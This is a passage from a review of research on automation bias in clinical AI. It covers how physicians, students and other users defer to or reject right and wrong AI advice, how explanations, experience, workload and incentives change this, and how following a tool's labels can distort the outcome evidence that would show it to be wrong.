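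Wrong advice does not always reduce attention. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive-care physicians looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe. They could see the recommended dose, which was sometimes surprising, whereas the breast screening readers had nothing on the screen to alert them to a missed cancer. The idea that clinicians search less may therefore apply better to omission errors than to commission errors.

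Direct evidence that clinicians skip checks is harder to find. Lyell and colleagues found both omission and commission errors in their prescribing experiment. They considered verification the key to preventing both, but noted that attempts to encourage it had met with little success. The errors show that verification failed, but not whether participants skipped it, did it badly or lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem.

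RSNA reports that the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, but that may be because they had become used to the software. A better test would record what clinicians do between seeing the advice and deciding, and compare it with what clinicians do when they receive no advice. The record could include which earlier scans they open, which areas they enlarge and which laboratory results they consult.

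### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Clinicians who understand how a tool can fail might check its advice more carefully. Qazi and colleagues studied 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions.

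All the physicians could use conventional medical resources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The 22 in the control group received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases without telling the physicians. Ethics committees have to weigh this form of deception. Three physicians scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

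| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives 95% confidence intervals of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the loss in reasoning score and 10.0 to 26.6 points for the loss in correct leading diagnoses. Both intervals are well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the trial was small.

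The effect on the cases with errors was probably larger than 14 points. If the reasoning score is an average across all six cases, and the three with unaltered advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did. The rest would not have seen its mistakes, so the average effect is smaller than the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice.

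Scores also varied more among the physicians who received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the control group. This would make sense if the errors seriously misled some physicians in some cases and had little effect elsewhere. But the physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the trial cannot show how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis.

The trial does not establish whether AI training works because, as Sánchez notes, every physician had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, 25 or none. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to errors. The same group has since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

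### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in the trial by Qazi and colleagues resembles that of any inaccurate information, including wrong advice from a colleague. A physician who reads a plausible but mistaken argument for pneumonia may diagnose pneumonia whether a person or a machine wrote it. If so, the trial would show that wrong information misleads physicians, which is less surprising than physicians being especially prone to trust machines.

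The trial cannot answer this objection, because both of its groups received advice from the same AI. The researchers varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from. They also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Invented figures for the accuracy of five groups of physicians show how much this can matter:

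| Advice on the same cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Right, from an AI | 90% |
| Right, from a colleague | 89% |
| Wrong, from an AI | 55% |
| Wrong, from a colleague | 57% |

A trial that compared only right and wrong AI advice would find a difference of 35 points. This combines the 15 points that right advice adds, compared with working alone, and the 20 that wrong advice takes away. Wrong advice from the colleague takes away 18 points, so only two of the 20 are specific to the AI. The figures for right advice also show whether physicians follow an AI more closely in general or only when it is wrong.

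The study in Pakistan had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the physicians' 14-point loss was harm from the wrong advice and how much was the missing benefit of right advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. If right advice had helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of their loss would be harm from the wrong advice. But the cases and the physicians were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

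In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of the advice matters. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had determined all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

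Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, which supports the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they still did worse when it was wrong. Physicians felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so some may have accepted the advice despite doubts.

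Susceptibility to wrong advice varied from person to person. Among the radiologists who received it, 28% misdiagnosed both patients and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. But two cases are too few to reliably identify who is easily misled, and physicians might have missed some of the diagnoses even without advice. Mistakes were especially common on X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored participants and led them to look for features that supported it, but they did not measure either step.

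The experiment does not rule out a smaller effect of the source, or one that depends on the kind of mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found an effect that depended on the kind of mistake among 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which answers were correct. The fair score, which the teachers could work out from the list, was either 8 or 2. When it was 8, and the 5 was therefore too harsh, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair score if they believed the 5 came from an AI than if they believed it came from a colleague. When the fair score was 2, and the 5 was too lenient, the stated source made no significant difference.

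Teachers marking schoolwork are a poor guide to how physicians diagnose patients, but the experimental design would work in medicine. Researchers could vary whether the wrong advice comes from an AI or a colleague and whether it exaggerates or understates the danger to the patient. Mixing both kinds of mistake could hide an effect that occurs with only one.

Even if the objection is right, wrong advice from software may do more damage than wrong advice from colleagues. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, and they can discuss the answer. Software can offer advice on every patient before the physician has formed a view, and it may repeat the same mistake with every similar patient. The objection matters more for prevention. If physicians follow wrong advice because they cannot tell it is wrong, making the advice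 easier to check may help more than warning them about machines.

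## Conditions that increase or reduce deference

Whether a clinician follows wrong advice may depend on the clinician's experience, the difficulty of the case, the effort it takes to disagree, the workload, or the explanation that comes with the advice. Researchers have studied all five, and their results often conflict. One reason is that a condition that makes clinicians follow more wrong advice usually makes them follow more right advice too. Whether the condition does harm then depends largely on how often the tool is right.

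### Experience

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a similar pattern with software that helps clinicians recognise autism. The software underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that describe relevant behaviour, and suggests a diagnosis based on how many official criteria those sentences meet. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. The researchers included two cases in which the software's suggestion was wrong.

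With the software, the clinicians made the right decision 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. Trainees and fully trained clinicians differed sharply:

| | Trainees | Fully trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 right (65%) | 15 of 22 right (68%) |
| With a right suggestion | 11 of 16 right (69%) | 9 of 16 right (56%) |
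| With a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 right | 4 of 6 right (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that the software can help inexperienced clinicians but also makes them vulnerable to its mistakes. The evidence for the benefit is very thin, because the trainees got 11 of 16 decisions right when the software's suggestions were correct and would have got between 10 and 11 right at their unaided rate.

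The evidence of vulnerability comes from only ten decisions about two children. If training made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 0 of 4 versus 4 of 6 about 8% of the time. The two cases may also have been hard for everyone. In one, clinicians were right in three of six decisions without the software and two of six with it, even though a sentence giving the diagnosis of autism had been left in the child's notes by mistake.

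Küper and colleagues studied a larger sample, dermatologists with up to 50 years of experience. Those with more experience trusted the AI less and relied on it less. They kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more corrections when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the rest. The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance.

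These figures may also explain why experience helped the radiologists more. The senior dermatologists were hardly better than their junior colleagues at judging the images unaided, so they had little extra skill to help them spot the AI's mistakes. Years in practice may make clinicians more reluctant to change their answers without making those answers better. A study that records only years of experience cannot separate this reluctance from skill, and a short test of unaided performance on the same task would be more informative.

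### Difficulty of the case

In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants rated their trust in the AI about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, for cases they considered at least moderately hard to diagnose. Their trust was lower even though clinicians have more reason to want advice on hard cases and are less able to judge it.

That result has two weaknesses as evidence about deference. First, it concerns stated trust, and the same participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Second, they rated each case's difficulty on the same screen as the AI's recommendation, so a recommendation that did not fit the symptoms could have both lowered their trust and made the case seem harder.

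*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias mostly in studies that involved prognosis (predicting what will happen), and suggests that the difficulty of this task contributed. But those studies also differed from the others in who took part and how much the participants cared about the result.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared mistakes of different difficulty within one experiment. The participants were 2,784 paid online workers, not clinicians. They checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared these figures and planted the errors.

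The workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to report emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted it.

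When the workers lacked the knowledge to judge a suggestion, they accepted wrong ones and rejected a right one. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so some of the differences may reflect those particular tables. Still, the distinction probably matters in medicine. A physician can notice a misplaced decimal point in a dose by looking at the number, but has to know which drugs are unsuitable for a patient with kidney disease to notice when one is suggested.

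### Effort needed to check and disagree

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. The second group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

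Both groups had to study the same table to judge a suggestion. The extra work came mainly from disagreeing, so the experiment does not show what happens when advice becomes harder to check. Clinical software can add similar work by requiring a written reason for every override. The AIM-NASH workflow does so by requiring a second pathologist after a two-point disagreement.

The effect of such a burden depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a tool advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them. Suppose also that requiring a written reason reduces the share of right recommendations that clinicians reject from 10% to 8%, and the share of wrong ones they catch from 60% to 50%. Clinicians then make 19 fewer needless overrides and miss five more errors. Accuracy improves, but the patients may be worse off if a missed error does much more harm than a needless override. In the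 experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than would be acceptable in a clinical tool.

Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it, and Beck and colleagues consider attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But scepticism helps when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, as they were here. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, so they could have been the less accurate group if the tool had been accurate.

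Checking is harder still when the tool has missed something. The autism software underlines the sentences behind its suggestion, which makes a mistaken label easy to find. But in the case with the leftover diagnosis, it labelled too few behaviours and so wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism. A clinician could find the missed behaviours only by reading the sentences the software had not underlined.

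### Workload

Clinicians may defer more when they are busy because they have less time to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight when they had only ten seconds per image. But a study in a working emergency department found that doctors used an AI tool less as their shifts went on.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit had access to SHAKED while a parallel unit worked without it. Together, the units treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

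The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth four hours later. Use also varied by task, and the odds were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue and to doctors' need to keep working quickly when the department fills up. This is plausible, but hours on shift are an imperfect measure of either. Doctors may simply have had fewer new questions late in a shift, when they were finishing with patients they had already assessed. The fall over the four weeks needs a separate explanation, since shifts presumably did not become longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system could help with.

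The study complicates but does not refute the claim that tired clinicians defer more, because it measured whether doctors opened the system, not whether they followed its advice. A doctor at the end of a shift might rarely open it but accept its answer without checking when they do. The pathologists could not choose whether to see the AI's estimate because it was already on the screen. Workload may therefore increase reliance on advice that appears automatically and reduce the use of advice that a clinician has to request. To test this, researchers would need to record both use and acceptance for each hour of a shift, and have experts judge whether the advice was right.

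### Explanations attached to the advice

Developers often add an explanation to the advice, such as a highlighted area on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning, hoping that it will help clinicians recognise when the advice is wrong. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced a model did not significantly protect hospital clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model.

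Other early studies had more favourable or neutral results, but their designs could not reveal much harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an image showing what had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the image could be due to chance. The surgeons saw the image only after the prediction, when many had presumably settled on an answer, and the average accuracy combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong.

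Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They asked 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan to choose the best of five drugs for each of 15 patients described in exam questions. Each student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. Students earned more money, and the researchers donated more to patients with ALS, when the points were closer to the right answer. The AI was right about 73% of the time, and the students had scored 62% on similar questions without AI.

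Half of the students saw only the advice, and the other half also saw the AI's reasoning. The reasoning raised the average probability that students gave to the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Even without the reasoning, students who received wrong advice on average gave the right drug less than the 20% it would have had from an even split.

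The effect depended on whether the student's first choice had been right:

| First choice | AI's advice | Final probability on the right drug, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when the student was wrong and the AI was right, and did the most harm when the student was right and the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, while readers take a convincing argument as a sign that the answer is right. The results fit this account. Explanations also made students more certain of their final answers when the AI was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, wrong advice most harmed students who had scored well but were unsure of themselves. They lost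 12.4 points, perhaps because they could reach the right answer but didn't know enough to dismiss a good argument for a wrong one.

On average, explanations raised accuracy by about three points because the AI was usually right. If their benefit when the AI was right and their harm when it was wrong did not change in size, the two would cancel out with an AI that was right 44% of the time, and below that explanations would do more harm than good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found the same pattern, with explanations making people follow advice more without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. This is a particular difficulty in research, because a team that does not yet know how accurate a tool is in its own patients cannot know whether the explanations will help.

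Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's two leading choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm from explanations worse, since explanations of wrong advice lowered the percentage students assigned to the right drug by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. Given the margins of error, that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation assigned the right drug 11.6%, while those who saw a single recommendation assigned it 7.3% with an explanation and 10.4% without. Explanations were still harmful when shown with probabilities, but students who saw both did no worse than those who saw a single recommendation. One reason may be that the AI's second choice was sometimes the right drug.

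### Rejecting good advice

The medical students often gave up right answers too easily, but many practising physicians defer too little. In the study by Küper and colleagues, when the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction only 10% of the time. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have classified 19 of the 24 images (79%) correctly. They classified 65% correctly, barely more than they had alone.

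A physician might have good reasons to discount an AI, such as doubts about its accuracy. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tried to remove this reason by comparing a hypothetical AI with a urine dipstick, a familiar test that was exactly as accurate. In the study, 372 primary care physicians in Denmark estimated the chance that fictional patients had a bacterial urinary tract infection, then revised each estimate after seeing a positive or negative result. Some physicians saw results from the dipstick, and others saw results from the AI, which used the patient's medical history and the dipstick.

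The physicians learned that either source would give a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative one for 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), and doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), and divides the odds by three. For a physician who starts at 50%, the average weights that physicians gave to each source imply these revised estimates:

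| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the stated accuracy | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians shown a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians shown an AI result | 65% | 35% |

Physicians' estimates were very close to the calculated answer when they saw the dipstick result. They moved their estimates 41% less on average when the result came from the AI, mainly because they gave too little weight to its negative results. About a third of those who saw the AI result barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. This distrust also affected treatment, as physicians who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

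Huang and colleagues asked physicians what they considered in deciding whether to use the AI. Those who ignored it tended to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency. None mentioned liability, perhaps because Danish doctors rarely face lawsuits. Physicians who ignored the AI did not differ noticeably from the others in age or prescribing quality, which is further evidence that experience alone does not determine reliance. However, their clinics made less use of email and video consultations.

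The experiment shows that physicians gave the AI too little weight, but it doesn't show that they rejected correct advice about a particular patient, because the fictional patients had no true diagnosis. Some physicians may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the researchers stated. Such doubt would be reasonable towards a new product in a clinic, but it would also mean that publishing a tool's accuracy isn't enough to make physicians use it appropriately.

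The same physicians could also give a result too much weight. In later cases, they saw an AI result together with the dipstick result that the AI had already taken into account. The dipstick added no information, but physicians treated it as independent confirmation. In comparable cases, a positive dipstick alongside a positive AI result nearly doubled their rate of antibiotic prescribing. Clinicians who distrust a tool may therefore still overestimate the evidence for a diagnosis when the tool's result is based partly on information they already have.

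An older trial is often cited as evidence of under-reliance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, little better than those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. This gap does not by itself show that the physicians saw a better answer and rejected it.

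But the physicians may never have seen the answer the model gave when it worked alone. For that test, the researchers used a prompt they had refined over several attempts, which included the full case and all the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 16 of the 25 with access to the model had previously used it less than once a month or not at all. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as an explanation. The scoring also gave credit for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do at length in seconds but a physician with ten minutes per case may cut short. To measure under-reliance, the researchers would have had to check the saved conversations for correct diagnoses that physicians saw but did not adopt.

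### What could reconcile the findings

The medical students and the dermatologists make a useful comparison because both groups answered before seeing the advice and worked with an AI that was more accurate than they were. When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. The students who saw no explanation ended up giving the right drug only 36% of the time on average. The measures are not identical, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

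The students had less training than the dermatologists and may have had less confidence in their own knowledge. The tasks also differed, since a recommended drug can remind a student of a fact from a textbook, but a percentage beside a skin image gives a dermatologist no new reason to see the image differently. The students also earned money for accuracy, so they could earn more by following an AI that was right more often than they were. The dermatologists were unpaid and could finish each case without changing their answer.

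Incentives may affect how much people defer to advice, but the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, while all four studies without such evidence used experts doing familiar work. It suggests that much automation bias arises because people have no incentive to check. Yet wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who were also experts doing familiar work. The dermatologists had no financial incentive and relied too little on the advice. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of their workers, which made no difference, though the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

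A better explanation may be that people with little time or motivation do whatever takes the least effort, and that this depends on the set-up:

| Setting | Easiest response | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who had to correct any figure they rejected | Accept the suggestion | More errors accepted |
| Dermatologists who had already given an answer | Keep the first answer | Right advice rejected |
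| Emergency doctors who had to open the system | Leave it closed | Advice not seen |

On this view, low motivation leads clinicians to over-rely on the advice when it is the default and to under-rely on it when their own answer is the default. This would also explain why workload has no consistent effect. But only the experiment with online workers varied the effort directly, so this remains a hypothesis for clinicians.

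It also cannot explain the Danish results, because physicians had to make the same adjustment to their estimate whether the result came from the AI or the dipstick, yet they changed it less for the AI. Huang and colleagues think training made the difference, since physicians learn early on that a negative dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than a positive one is at confirming it. The physicians had no such rule for the AI and treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although they had the figures to work out the difference. Clinicians who join a trial of a new tool also lack such a rule, and a few weeks of use may not teach them when to rely on it.

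## Why patient outcomes may not expose a wrong tool

Clinicians who follow a wrong tool may see fewer of the patient outcomes that would reveal its error. If a program predicts that a drug won't help certain patients and they recover on it anyway, the clinician has reason to doubt the program. But a clinician who follows the program gives those patients the drug less often, and so sees fewer such recoveries.

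### How following advice distorts the evidence

Suppose 70% of patients with a disease recover with a drug and 20% recover without it. The drug's effectiveness is the difference, 50 percentage points. A program labels some patients as highly sensitive to the drug and others as less sensitive, but the labels carry no information, so the drug works equally well in both groups. A physician who believes the labels treats 80% of the first group and 50% of the second.

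| Label | Recoveries with the drug | Recoveries without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 |
| Low sensitivity | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 100 |

The physician sees 60% of one group recover and 45% of the other, which seems to confirm the labels. The whole gap comes from the physician's decisions about whom to treat. Comparing treated with untreated patients within each group would reveal the mistake, because their recovery rates differ by 50 percentage points in both.

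The more closely a physician follows the labels, the harder it becomes to compare treated and untreated patients. A physician who treats 28 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients has only two untreated patients for comparison, and there is a 64% chance that neither recovers. If neither does, the drug would seem to raise the recovery rate by 70 percentage points. A physician who treats all 30 has no untreated patients for comparison.

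### Two experiments with physicians

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's label was meaningless when they had the evidence to do so. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still in development and not proven to work. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients in random order. The AI had supposedly labeled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians had no clinical details beyond the label, such as symptoms or other illnesses, and no information about how the AI worked.

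For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second, it had no effect, but 70% of patients recovered anyway.

The researchers recruited 120 physicians for the first experiment. They excluded six who failed an attention check on the instructions and nine who failed one in a questionnaire about AI, leaving 105. For the second experiment, they recruited 121 and excluded three who failed the check on the instructions, leaving 118.

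| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the AI's label in both experiments and still believed it after 60 results. In the first, their average rating for the "low sensitivity" group was almost exactly right, but they left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated. Treating them would have produced about seven more recoveries. In the second, they judged a useless drug moderately effective, even in the group the AI had labeled unlikely to respond.

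In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI had seemed and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer significantly predicted which patients the physicians treated, another sign that stated trust predicts behaviour poorly.

### Why the feedback taught so little

The distortion in the worked example may partly explain the results of the first experiment. At the physicians' average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who compared those recovery rates would have found support for the label.

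This can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. But physicians who noticed only the patients who took the drug and got better would have counted about 16 in one group and eight in the other. Psychologists call the resulting belief a causal illusion, in which people connect a cause and an effect because the two often coincide. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) found that the more often people used a useless medicine, the more likely they were to believe in it. Similarly, the physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients rated the useless drug higher for that group (a correlation of 0.57), although some may have used it more because they had come to believe in it.

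Another possibility is that physicians ignored how many patients recovered without the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for the favoured group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) describes earlier research in which prompting people to attend to untreated patients weakened the illusion. It also led them to give the drug to fewer patients, so they had more untreated patients to learn from.

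The label may also affect judgement directly. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave a similar task to 99 internet users, some of whom had an ample budget for the drug. In the experiment with an effective drug, the users with ample budgets treated the two patient groups at similar rates and so saw fairly balanced evidence. They still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

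Following the label may have been reasonable. The disease was fictional, so the physicians had no prior knowledge they could use to check the AI, and they may have assumed that someone had validated it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are trained to work within established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. These reasons justify the first few treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all the results.

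The experiments had no group of physicians who worked without a label, so they cannot show how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the label. They also had no group that received the same label from a human source, but the earlier study, which did not attribute its labels to AI, found much the same pattern, so the effect is probably not specific to AI. How far it extends to real care is uncertain. Real patients have histories that could make a doctor doubt a label, but their outcomes have many causes and may take months to appear, which should make a false label harder to detect.

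### Misjudging a drug by subgroup

Investigators could make the same mistake in an early drug trial where every participant receives the drug. A tool might mark some participants as likely to respond, and those participants might do better than the others. The investigators could then conclude that the tool identifies who benefits from the drug, when it has only identified who would have done well without it.

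*Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of bladder cancer treatment, distinguishes prognostic markers, which forecast the course of the disease, from predictive markers, which identify who benefits from a particular treatment. Showing that a marker is predictive requires a randomised trial that measures it in both the treatment and comparison groups, and a statistical test of whether the treatment's effect differs with the marker.

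One AI label with evidence of this kind uses biopsy images and clinical data to predict which men with prostate cancer will benefit from adding short-term hormone therapy to radiotherapy. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a 2025 statement from German radiation oncologists, lists a randomised trial as the source of the validation data. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, published in 2026, reports interim results from 200 patients. The label changed 27.5% of final decisions. About 70% of the patients who had first chosen hormone therapy decided against it, while 2.4% of the others switched to it.

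Those changes may well have spared men the side effects of a treatment they did not need. But doctors who act on the label this often will treat few of the men labelled unlikely to benefit, so they can learn little from their own patients about whether the label is right. They have to rely on the earlier randomised data for that.

Random assignment corrects the distortion in the worked example because participants get the drug by chance rather than by label. But investigators who know both the label and the treatment can reintroduce bias. They may keep a "sensitive" participant who is doing badly on the drug for longer, or give additional treatment to a participant they expect the drug not to help.

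They may also judge outcomes differently. For example, a drug in a trial might raise the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both groups, but the assessor counts borderline improvements as recoveries only in treated participants labelled "sensitive". If that adds eight recoveries per 100, the drug will appear to add 58 points in the "sensitive" group and 50 in the other. Knowing that the trial is randomised may not protect the assessor's judgement. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) found that telling people about random assignment did not reduce causal illusions.

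Blinding addresses these problems by hiding who received which treatment. This gives clinicians and participants less opportunity to change other aspects of care, and makes outcome assessors' expectations less able to favour the drug. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials. Unblinded assessment made treatments look better, multiplying the odds ratio by 0.86, where lower values mean greater benefit. A true odds ratio of 0.80 would appear as about 0.69. Comparisons between different trials gave less certain results, and one that adjusted for other differences in trial design found no clear effect.

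Trials that test a label need to hide both the label and the treatment from assessors. An assessor who sees the label but not the treatment might rate participants labelled "sensitive" too generously in both arms. The estimate of the drug's effect could still be about right, but the label would seem to predict recovery better than it does.

### Predictions that make themselves look accurate

A prediction can also change the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two clinical examples of such "performative" predictions. A forecast that a patient will return to hospital may prompt care that prevents the return, which makes an accurate model look wrong. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient's death can then make the model look accurate even if it was wrong.

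van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

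To illustrate the effect on the model's apparent accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour and all of them receive radiotherapy at first.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. The policy has raised the AUC by widening the gap between the groups, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died.

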